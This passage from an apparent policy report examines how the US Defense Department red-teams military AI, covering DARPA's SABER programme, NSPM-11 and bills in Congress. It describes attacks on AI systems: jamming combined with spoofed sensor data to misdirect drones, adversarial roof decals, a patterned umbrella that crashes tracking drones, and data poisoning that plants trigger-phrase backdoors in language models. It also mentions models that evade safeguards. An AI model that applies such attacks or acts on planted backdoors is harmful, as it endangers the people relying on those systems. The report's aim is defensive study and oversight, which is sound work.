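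### The argument from speed

People who want no new unit can also argue that lives are lost when testing delays a useful system. Suppose an army has a model that warns outposts of incoming drones, and expects it to save three lives a month. If a red-team review delays the model by two months, the army can expect to lose six lives that the model would have saved. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten chance that the model has a flaw an enemy could use to kill 40 people, and that the review would find and fix such a flaw half the time. On average the review would save 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 lives, so the army would expect to lose fewer lives by skipping it.

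The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. If the red team started while engineers were still building the system and held up delivery by only a week, the delay would lead to about 0.7 deaths and the review would be worth doing. With a two-month delay, the review breaks even only if the chance of a flaw is three in ten. The army will not know that chance in advance and may have to do some testing to estimate it.

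There is also a strategic argument for rapid testing. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from an American foreign-policy think tank, describes a plausible way for the United States to get ahead of China through faster learning, faster integration and faster replacement of whatever fails. Faster replacement depends on rapid testing, because the department has to find out that something has failed before it can replace it.

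The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made speed its policy in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and can waive any of the department's own rules, but not laws passed by Congress, that slow the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" the board is to deal with, along with data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring.

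Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said it now treated these barriers as operational risks and added, "we are blowing up these barriers." Officials had already shown that they would not welcome new reviewers. When they moved the department's AI office into its research organisation, they promised that the change "will not create additional review layers", as CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* recorded.

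According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the memorandum also directs the AI office to make sure that vendors can deploy their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". This is a condition for selling to the department and does not require units to adopt every new model within a month. Still, a red team that takes two months over each assessment would be only halfway through when the 30 days ended. If the vendor then released another version, the team might never catch up.

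Congress has put some limits on the board. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, in a summary of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, report that the act requires the department to develop a standardised framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The board cannot waive that duty. But the department fills in the details, and Lawfare observed that the strategy's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" could lead to a framework that emphasises safety less than the text of the act suggests. If the department created DeHenre's unit by internal policy, the board could waive a program's obligation to submit to its tests. The unit would be much better protected from such waivers if Congress created it and required the testing in law.

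### Why soldiers might not use an untested system

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry dispute the argument from speed but not its aim. They say the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. But they think an armed force gains an advantage by using a technology widely, not merely by having the newest version first. Wide use requires evaluation, trained people and suitable policies, and the department has been slower to build these than to remove rules.

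Kane and Chaudhry argue that language models are especially unsuited to hasty testing because they do many tasks, change constantly and vary enormously in reliability. On one benchmark they cite, models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models, but the spread is a reason to test a model on the task it will do. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and bypass it.

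Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite danger, that people may defer too much to a model that gives fluent advice with precise coordinates. Their account of the 2026 US campaign against Iran makes this look like the more immediate risk. US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven targeting system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff working at that pace are clearly not ignoring the software. Both dangers could still be real, since crews may rely on a fluent system until it fails badly and then switch it off.

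Their point about trust changes the drone-warning calculation, because the model saves three lives a month only if soldiers act on its warnings. If half of them ignore it, it saves 1.5, and a two-month delay leads to three deaths instead of six. If a review persuaded the doubters by showing them when the warnings were reliable, the model would save another 1.5 lives a month. That would make up for the delay in two months, even if the review fixed no flaws. The National Academies committee likewise held that testing gives users "justified confidence" in a system, meaning trust based on evidence of how it performs.

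More recent events partly support Kane and Chaudhry. They report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and did not explain the projects' progress. In May, it also increased the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. The president again demanded speed in a June memorandum, NSPM-11. The missed deadline suggests that removing rules was not enough to deliver working systems, but it does not show that poor testing was the cause.

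They argue for more evaluation, which any of the four arrangements could supply. The choice among them is mainly about who controls the testers and their findings. None of the proposals clearly gives the testers themselves the power to stop a system. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the table gives the most natural reading.

| Position | Who employs the testers | Who tasks them | Who sees the results | Who can stop fielding |
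|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central unit (DeHenre) | The Defense Department, with contractors' help at first | The Defense Department | The department and the program office | Unclear: DeHenre wanted new "authorities" but did not define them |
| Independent body (MITRE) | An organisation outside any single agency or company | The buying agency, if the law requires a test before purchase | The agency and vendor, and the public where appropriate | The agency, by refusing to buy |
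| Contractors and automated tools (Schulman) | A company, whose software may do much of the work | The office that holds the contract | That office and the company | The officials who already approve fielding |
| Existing offices (National Academies) | The armed service | A senior official for AI testing | Testers, program offices and users | The officials who already approve fielding |

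## What armed forces have built since 2020

The Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had a machine-learning red team two months before DeHenre published her proposal. Since then an Army research institute has started similar work, DARPA has hired companies to build an experimental team, and the White House and Congress have added plans of their own. These efforts differ mainly in what the attackers may attack and who employs them.

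### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's testers

In May 2020 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) said its Test, Evaluation and Assessment team's job was to judge AI systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The team tested every AI product the center made, first the algorithm, then the system around it, then the system in operation. It also worked on test standards for the center and advised designers on ethical problems. Jane Pinelis, who led the team, was looking for more testers and analysts.

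The team had achieved less by then. It had bought a test harness, software that runs a model on prepared data and scores the results, for a logistics project. The testers used it to compare vendors' models and recommend which to field. They planned to extend it to the center's other projects and eventually offer it to testers across the department. Such a harness is useful for measuring accuracy, but it does not simulate an enemy's attacks.

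WIRED's *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems by Hacking Itself* reported in July 2021 that JAIC had recently formed a unit to collect, vet and distribute machine-learning models, some open-source and some from industry, to groups across the department. A red team called the Test and Evaluation Group would probe these pretrained models for weaknesses. A separate cybersecurity team would search AI code and data for hidden flaws.

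Testing models at the center before release was a sensible use of a small number of experts. Suppose twelve program offices take the same vision model from the center. If an enemy has planted a backdoor in the model, a red team that finds it before release protects all twelve systems with one test. But each office will then train the model further on its own images and connect it to its own sensors, and either step can introduce a weakness after the red team has finished. DeHenre wanted a team that would also judge how an attack affects an operation, which nobody can do by examining a model before it is assigned to a mission.

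Outsiders who spoke to WIRED welcomed the team but doubted how much it could do. Andrew Lohn of CSET warned that models from private companies would be harder to secure, because the department might not know how the companies had developed them, and that poisoned training data can look normal to a person. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said nobody knew how to make a system that perfectly resists attack. A red team could therefore tell a program office which attacks had worked, but could not certify that a model was safe.

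In 2022 the department merged the center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office, which later organised crowdsourced tests of medical chatbots. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that the office lead a set of joint AI activities for the department. It is unclear whether the Test and Evaluation Group remained a unit after the merger, or whether its successors attack models as well as measure them.

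### The Army finds it has no one to do the work

The Army's experience suggests that JAIC's early start did not spread far. In an interview for AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* in about 2024, Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, who ran the data and decision sciences division of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, said that the ability to assess all kinds of AI system, and to train people to do so, "does not yet exist at scale". The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, which usually does the service's red-teaming, had never done it "from a counter-AI perspective". He expected the necessary capabilities to take another couple of years.

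Bastian's institute was filling part of the gap. It had already helped the office responsible for TITAN, an Army targeting system, red-team its data and AI. It was starting to advise Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for developing and delivering AI models, on how to test against attack and quantify the security risk of a given weakness. It was also helping work out how to red-team the Army's next command-and-control system, for which he said suitable exercises and playbooks barely existed. He expected the danger to grow as the Army put the software on smaller devices in lower-level units, where an enemy has more chance to manipulate parts of the system.

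The institute was also developing PROTECT, a software platform for an Army research centre. A user submits a model and its data, and the software runs simulated attacks and reports the weaknesses it finds. A tool like this lets a program's engineers test their own model without waiting for a red team. But those engineers also choose which attacks to run and decide what to do about the results, so PROTECT cannot replace an independent red team.

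According to AFCEA, the institute gets most of its funding from other organisations, including Army laboratories, the National Security Agency and DARPA. Its work is therefore probably tied to their priorities. It can advise an Army program that asks for help, but Bastian did not describe any power to test a program without its agreement.

### SABER and the claim that the risks are unknown

Bastian then took the problem to DARPA, where he manages SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). DARPA writes on the programme's web page, *SABER*, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because the department has little ability to assess deployed systems for weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and because the attacks known from research have not been demonstrated in operational settings.

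Bastian (2025) presented the programme *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* to potential bidders in March 2025 and told them that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. The department had no test ground where a team could combine physical and digital attacks, no adequate tools and no established tactics. None of its organisations had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing an AI red team. Cyber red teams, by contrast, already follow a set sequence of phases, from understanding a system's security requirements to a full adversarial assessment.

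Bastian was justifying a new programme, so he had a reason to make the gap sound wide. But he had spent the previous years advising Army programmes on this work. His account is hard to reconcile with JAIC's statement in 2020 that its testers assessed systems against realistic threats. The most likely explanation is that those testers seldom attacked a complete system in the field. Some units may also have carried out such attacks in secret. In either case, DARPA was saying it did not know how large the risk was, which does not show that the risk is large.

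### Attacks that combine several methods

Most academic researchers attack the model alone. Bastian wants SABER's team to attack the whole chain from the sensor to the decision, and he marked eight places where an enemy could interfere:

- the surroundings, which an enemy can alter so that the system collects poisoned training data
- the sensors themselves
- the link that carries data from the sensors
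- the database that holds the training data
- the model, which an intruder could poison directly
- the feed of live data into the finished model
- the model's answers, which an enemy can study to copy the model or reconstruct its training data
- the scene in front of the sensor, where an enemy can place a trigger or a misleading pattern

The team will combine physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare methods, which Bastian abbreviates to PACE. He calls a sequence of these methods an "AI kill chain" and says that no earlier work combined all four.

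His drone example shows why combining jamming with misleading sensor data matters. Engineers are adding AI to drones so that the drones can finish a mission when jamming cuts them off from their operators. An attacker could jam the radio link, leaving the drone to rely on its own perception, and then feed it misleading sensor data to send it somewhere else. Jamming alone would fail because the drone can fly without its operator, and misleading data alone might fail because the operator could notice something odd and step in.

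The rules restrict an attack's effect more tightly than its method. A hacker who shuts down a vehicle's computer is conducting ordinary cyber warfare, which does not count, but using the same access to alter the camera images so that the model misreads them does. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier thinking had been "overly focused on the model".

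DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) restricts the programme's exercises to discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things instead of generating text or pictures, so language models are excluded. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry is already red-teaming generative models but is not concentrating on older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

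### Two exercises, one on the ground and one in the air

SABER is a 24-month programme. After four months of planning, the team will spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a self-flying drone with rotors, leaving about two months to write up the lessons and tactics. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments lasting at least a week each, at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

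The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to reach a goal. Its engineers, the blue team, try to raise its average speed, and the red team tries to lower that speed by corrupting what the vehicle perceives. The vehicle may carry cameras, thermal imagers, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and GPS, and the red team's task will be difficult if these sensors back each other up. When one bidder asked whether fooling a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the team would have to consider effects on several.

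The same question referred to the ground system as RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road vehicles that drive themselves. DARPA has since run its final RACER experiment, at Fort Irwin in California, and describes the technology as ready for transition. If RACER is the target, the red team will be attacking a mature system that the armed forces could adopt soon, which is far more useful than attacking a laboratory model. DARPA says it aims to assess ground and air systems that the forces could deploy within one to three years.

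The drone will fly reconnaissance and strike missions, and the blue team will measure how many it completes. It has fewer sensors than the ground vehicle, mainly an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one, but it can approach a target from any direction. Bastian chose two such different machines so that tactics that work on both should also work on new battlefield systems. This is plausible for other vehicles that steer by camera, but much less so for software that searches satellite images or classifies radar signals.

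The team will run attacks with varying knowledge of the target, from full access to the model to almost none. The results should therefore help show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker cannot see inside the system, which laboratory studies usually leave open. The team will also test poisoned data, although DARPA did not promise bidders that the blue team would always retrain on the data they had poisoned.

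DARPA will score the red team as well as the vehicles. Let P be the share of the vehicle's normal performance that survives an attack, T the time the team needs to create the attack and C the cost, with T and C each adjusted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c reflect how much each one matters, and add up to one. The team's effectiveness is then:

R = 1 / (a·P + b·T + c·C)

Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 10, so that P is 0.5. If T is 0.6, C is 0.4 and the three weights are equal, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, T falls to 0.3, the denominator falls to 0.4 and R rises to 2.5, a 25% improvement, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

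DARPA wants R to rise 10% above its starting value by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth. The example would meet the target for the third experiment without any extra damage. It makes sense to reward speed and low cost, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that takes an afternoon than one that takes a year. But readers of SABER's results will need to see P separately to tell whether the vehicles are in more danger or the attackers are only more efficient.

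Some details of the scheme are unresolved. Bastian proposed 1/R as a rough measure of operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks do more damage, so a low value would have to mean high risk. For the drone, he listed the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, that would lower the team's score for making more missions fail, so DARPA presumably intends to use the success rate under attack.

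### Hired attackers and a government crew

DARPA asked outsiders to bid instead of recruiting a red team from inside the armed forces, and told them it was deciding "who to hire to be part of the to-be-created AI red team". Some of the selected companies and research groups invent attack techniques, and another contractor combines these into a toolkit. A government team leads the development of tactics and carries out the attacks during the exercises. Bastian's plan puts military operators on the red team alongside government bodies, research centres and industry.

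This divides the work roughly as DeHenre proposed for the early years, with contract specialists working beside people who know the missions. The government keeps control of the tactics, and the companies supply most of the new methods. Exercise participants need at least a Secret clearance and must attend in person. When a bidder suggested a distributed crowd of red-teamers, DARPA answered that on-site work would make that difficult.

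DARPA has limited the team to finding weaknesses and excluded defence from its work. The blue teams will learn what went wrong, but the team will not make their systems more robust. This keeps the two-year programme manageable and leaves repairs to the offices that own the systems.

DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025 but awarded the contracts later. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), an award notice dated 6 February 2026, records a $3,888,370 contract that BAE Systems won on 1 February. DARPA agreed to repay the company's costs because it considered the research too uncertain for a fixed price. Lockheed Martin won a $4,699,075 contract on the same date, according to BidPulsar's copy of the company's award notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

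In May 2026 Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract. Kitware leads the work on physical-world attacks, and its team includes Scientific Systems Company, which has experience with autonomous systems. The three awards total about $12.6 million. DARPA had warned bidders that the budget was limited.

If the 24 months began on 1 February, planning ended in May and the team should have completed two experiments on the ground vehicle by September. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish much, because SABER is a Secret-level programme and participants need DARPA's approval before they submit a paper. The risks may therefore remain largely unknown to the public even after the department understands them better.

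### Who inherits SABER

DARPA normally hands its projects to other organisations once it has shown that an idea works. For SABER, it named the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Army's Threat Systems Management Office and US Cyber Command as intended recipients, and said the list was incomplete. SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency as a partner in the programme.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could require the services to use SABER's methods. The attackers would fit most naturally in the threat systems office, which already plays the enemy, but according to Bastian it had no experience of attacking AI. Cyber Command has people who know how to break into networks, but that is only one of the four kinds of attack that SABER combines.

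DARPA's plans also point towards several teams. In DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), an early notice to industry, the toolkit was meant to "enable future AI red teams" in the department and the wider government. Bastian ultimately wants software that takes a description of an AI system and recommends which attacks to try, which would let less experienced teams do the work. When it announced the programme, DARPA quoted him as hoping to start a red-teaming "ecosystem" across the department, which could include a central unit like DeHenre's but would not require one.

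### Testing the language models that SABER leaves out

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in 2025 the department announced generative AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The department then planned to release its GenAI.mil tool to millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. An enemy could attack such systems by prompt injection, which SABER's team will not test.

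The Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, tried to fill this gap in March 2026. It and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a system that could evaluate any AI model from any contractor. Peck reported in *Military Times* that the system had to support "automated red-teaming, including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns". Companies had until 24 March to respond.

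Besides checking whether a model gives correct answers, the two offices wanted the system to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and to measure the workload of the people involved. They also wanted it to simulate a failing network and other operational stress under conditions that testers can reproduce. For example, a team could use it to discover that an analyst in a quiet office notices when an injected instruction fools an intelligence assistant, but misses it when the network is slow and reports are piling up.

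JAIC had bought its own test harness six years earlier and hoped to share it with the whole department. The Defense Innovation Unit's request suggests that the department still lacked a common system, or at least one that suited current models. Even if the new system works, people will have to invent new attacks and decide whether a successful attack matters to the mission. The request was for a tool and doesn't specify who would do this work.

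### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) contains several provisions on testing in addition to its demand for speed. It requires the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect America's most advanced AI. The NSA is to do its part through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023.

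These partnerships "may include" joint AI red-team exercises, but the companies can refuse to take part, and the agencies can form partnerships without any red-teaming. The exercises also differ in purpose from DeHenre's, because the partnerships exist to secure the companies' technology, including against model theft. An exercise might show that a spy could steal a model's weights without showing whether an Army unit uses that model safely.

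The memorandum sets firmer requirements for test methods. It gave the Defense Department, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating and verifying national-security AI. Several agencies had the same deadline to write a joint strategy that sets basic security practices. The White House reviews the documents before publication and may keep some of the methods secret, so the agencies could have met the deadline even if nothing has been published.

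The test range is less certain. Officials had 90 days to draw up a plan for giving agencies enough computing power, and the plan "should include" an AI test range for national-security uses if Congress provides the money. Bastian had complained a year earlier that AI red teams had nowhere to combine physical and digital attacks. A range could solve that problem, but the memorandum includes it in a plan for advanced computing, so officials might build a secure data centre for testing software, without space for physical tests such as driving a vehicle past a painted decoy.

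NSPM-11 also calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts whom agencies can call on when needed. The reserve could bring in people who would never take a permanent government job, including some of the best attackers of commercial models. Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, point out that the memorandum does not explain how officials will create the reserve. They ask whether companies might feel obliged to lend staff in order to do business with the Pentagon. If so, a reservist could end up testing their employer's product or a competitor's.

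### What Congress has passed and proposed

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 has a separate subtitle on AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) records. Basumallik and colleagues report that, besides the standard framework for assessing models now in use, the act requires department-wide guidelines for buying future models. It also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

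An assessment framework can require someone to attack a model before the department uses it, or it can require only accuracy scores and paperwork. The department's choice will determine whether the framework creates any work for a red team. The committee could press for a requirement to attack models, but its members make policy and do not test systems.

For the House's fiscal year 2027 defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber and information technology proposed a permanent programme to report, track, analyse and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called the programme the first of its kind and noted that the proposal provides for protected disclosures but leaves other details vague.

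Like a central team, such a programme would let one service look up a weakness that another had already found. But its record would depend on how well each office tests its own systems, because an office that never attacks them will have few vulnerabilities to report.

The full committee approved the bill with the support of all its Republicans and several Democrats, including Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, according to MeriTalk. Twelve Democrats voted against it. The bill still seemed to be unfinished in October 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which called for adding safeguards to the bill.

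Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to make large suppliers tell the Pentagon more about their own security. They introduced their bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The reporting duties grew out of a broader military AI bill from June, *S. 4656* (Gillibrand, 2026).

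S. 5601 would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department. It would cover only those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years or that use a model from a company that had. These companies would have to report who has access to their model weights, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. Vincent reports that they would have 72 hours to disclose a national security incident and seven days to disclose a serious vulnerability after learning that it was serious. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

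A red team could use this information. If a company admitted that its model had once ignored a safeguard, government testers could try to make the model do it again inside a military application. But the bill relies on companies to notice and report their own problems, whereas a red team looks for problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention.

### How the American bodies compare with DeHenre's team

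DeHenre wanted a central, standing team that the government would lead and staff. The table applies those four conditions to the American bodies that test military AI or might soon. It does not cover Britain, NATO, Israel, Australia or China, so it cannot show whether any of them has come closer to her design.

| Body | Central | Standing | Government-led | Government-staffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
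| JAIC's red team | Largely: it vetted models for groups across the department | In 2021, yes; unclear since the merger of 2022 | Yes | Probably in part: JAIC was recruiting testers |
| Army Cyber Institute | No: it mainly helps Army programs | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| SABER's red team | No: it tests two kinds of vehicle as a demonstration | No: it lasts 24 months | Yes | No: companies work beside a government team |
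| NSA's AI Security Center | Partly: its partnerships serve all national-security agencies | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation system | Possibly: it should work on any model | Only if the department buys and maintains it | Yes | No: it is a vendor's software |
| NSPM-11's reserve of experts | Possibly: it would serve many agencies | The reserve would be, but its members would work as needed | Yes | No: its members come from outside government |

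JAIC's red team was the closest to the structure DeHenre proposed, but its reported job was to check models before other offices adopted them. SABER's team comes closest to doing the work she had in mind, because it attacks complete systems in realistic conditions and includes military operators. It is also the least permanent. DeHenre was willing to start with contractors, as SABER has, but DARPA has not announced a plan to replace them with government staff, and Kitware's contract lasts only two years. Unless one of the organisations on DARPA's list hires the attackers or trains its own, the department could receive SABER's toolkit in 2028 without the people who best know how to use it.

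## How serious the threat to fielded military AI is

SABER may show how well attacks work against military vehicles, but the Defense Department may keep the results secret. For now, the case for a specialist red team depends on public evidence, and people who cite it often fail to distinguish three claims: that attackers can break machine-learning models, that enemies are already breaking military ones, and that specialists would find weaknesses ordinary testers miss. Nearly all the published research is about the first claim. A separate unit is worth its cost only if enemies attack models now or soon will, and if specialists would also find more than ordinary testers.

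In a primer for policymakers, Andrew Lohn of CSET called machine-learning systems "rife with vulnerabilities", National Defense Magazine reported. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study he also worked on, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. The two views are compatible because a model that fails easily in a laboratory may still be hard to attack from a battlefield.

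### Attacks on cameras and drones

The department was paying for research on this problem before DeHenre wrote her article. In 2020 Shipp and colleagues listed DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme (GARD) among the efforts that had advanced research on dependable AI, but said that someone still had to quantify how much real-world risk a workable attack poses. In a passage that CSET reproduced, DARPA said academic attacks were growing more complex but needed "progressively less knowledge" about their targets. When it started SABER, DARPA still considered the operational risk largely unknown.

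Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target. They trained a small network that classified everyday pictures correctly 73% of the time, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who lacked its training data and guessed its design wrongly still cut it to 18%, so secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. However, these attackers could alter the image itself, which an enemy in the field can rarely do.

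*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares attacks tested on a computer with attacks tested outdoors. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older model retrained on overhead pictures of cars. On the computer, patterned strips around a car reduced the detector's confidence that it was looking at an object by 86% on average, and a patterned poster on the roof reduced it by 73%. Outdoors, the poster worked better than the strips. For cars filmed from about 40 metres up, the poster reduced the normal confidence score by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 25% or 57%. From a drone at 60 metres, the poster reduced it by 25% to 79%. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so these measurements are probably older than the paper.

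Part of the effect may come from covering the car, whatever the pattern. In computer tests, the designed roof poster cut the detector's average precision, a standard score that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, from 56 to 6. A poster with a random pattern cut it to 20, about 72% of that drop. The designed pattern had a clearer advantage on the confidence measure, which the random one reduced by only 29%. The outdoor results include no random poster, so they don't show how well a plain sheet of cardboard would have worked.

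Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed adversarial roof decals that a real printer could reproduce and compared them with ordinary decals of the same size. In simulated overhead images, the adversarial decals made four detectors miss between 3% and 7% of the vehicles they would otherwise have found. After the team subtracted the losses that the ordinary decals caused, the remaining loss was at most 2.6 percentage points for any detector.

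Segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of drawing a box around the vehicle, did worse. The decals added almost 60 percentage points to the failure rate of one such model, although it had found only 27% of the vehicles in clean images. Against another segmentation model, with the camera nearly overhead, a decal succeeded 69% of the time from a height of 19 to 30 metres but less than 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

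The same team found that a decal loses most of its effect when it has to work on more than one image. In a test on 24 simulated images, a decal fitted to a single image made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. One that had to work across many vehicles, heights and positions made it miss 6.5%. An army can't repaint its lorries for each photograph the enemy takes, so it could expect a result much closer to the lower figure.

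Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the range of heights they had simulated. This result is inconclusive because their simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12% for nearly overhead views. At that rate, 21 independent attempts would all fail about one time in fifteen. The photographs came from only seven separate poses, and seven independent attempts would all fail about 40% of the time. The researchers calculated an upper limit of 13% for the true success rate and warned readers not to apply it to full-size vehicles outdoors.

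Attackers have had more success against drones that fly close to people. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a team at the University of California, Irvine, attacked drones that follow a chosen person at a steady distance. When the person opened an umbrella printed with a special pattern, the drone misjudged the distance and flew closer until it crashed or was near enough to catch. The attack succeeded every time against drones whose tracking model the team knew. The team also captured or crashed three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without knowing their tracking models.

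This is better evidence of a practical threat than a mislabelled photograph, because the drone kept moving and taking new pictures during the attack. The team mainly considered drones that track a person from within 20 metres, as consumer models typically do. An infantry section might meet a small drone at that range. A reconnaissance aircraft several kilometres up would see far less of the umbrella, and the experiment provides no evidence that it would be fooled.

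### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment of its kind on poisoned training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

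Just 250 malicious documents in the training text were enough to poison models of every size tested, though 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker might get 250 documents onto the public web without much trouble, so large models look much easier to poison than people had thought.

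Gibberish would rarely mislead an intelligence analyst, but smaller experiments in the same paper came closer to a dangerous attack. The team taught one model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and others to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. None of the experiments taught a model to leave an enemy brigade out of a report, and the models trained from scratch were small by 2026 standards.

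Ordinary accuracy tests would miss such a backdoor. A specialist red team might miss it too, because it would have little chance of guessing the trigger phrase. The result supports checking where training data comes from more than attacking a finished model, although a military buyer can't do much checking without the vendor's help.

### Why an enemy might choose something simpler

Tests that researchers call realistic can be undemanding by military standards. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for instance, calls photographs of 1:24 scale model cars "real-world tests". Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues complain in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, as SABER's manager does, that researchers often study a model in isolation.

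Other parts of a military system can compensate when a model fails. Zhang and colleagues imagined an army that searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals, then has people check whatever the software flags. Paint that fools the camera would not hide the asset's radio signals. Repeated observation also helps the searcher. If a pattern hides a launcher from the detector on seven looks out of ten, and a drone gets ten independent looks, the launcher has only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of staying hidden throughout. Successive video frames are far from independent, so the true figure would be higher, but a success rate for single images still overstates the enemy's chance of staying hidden.

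Human observers are another obstacle for enemies, because a garish pattern that defeats the software may still catch the eye of anyone who looks at the picture. *VFACamou* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing designs and describes camouflage meant to hide soldiers from both drones and human observers. In experiments, the camouflage reduced detection by several models, so this obstacle may not last.

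Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known argument against treating laboratory attacks as a guide to what real attackers do in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They wrote that abundant real-world evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics to subvert machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against mathematical attacks. For example, criminals cropped and blurred images to get past a phishing detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the group's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors.

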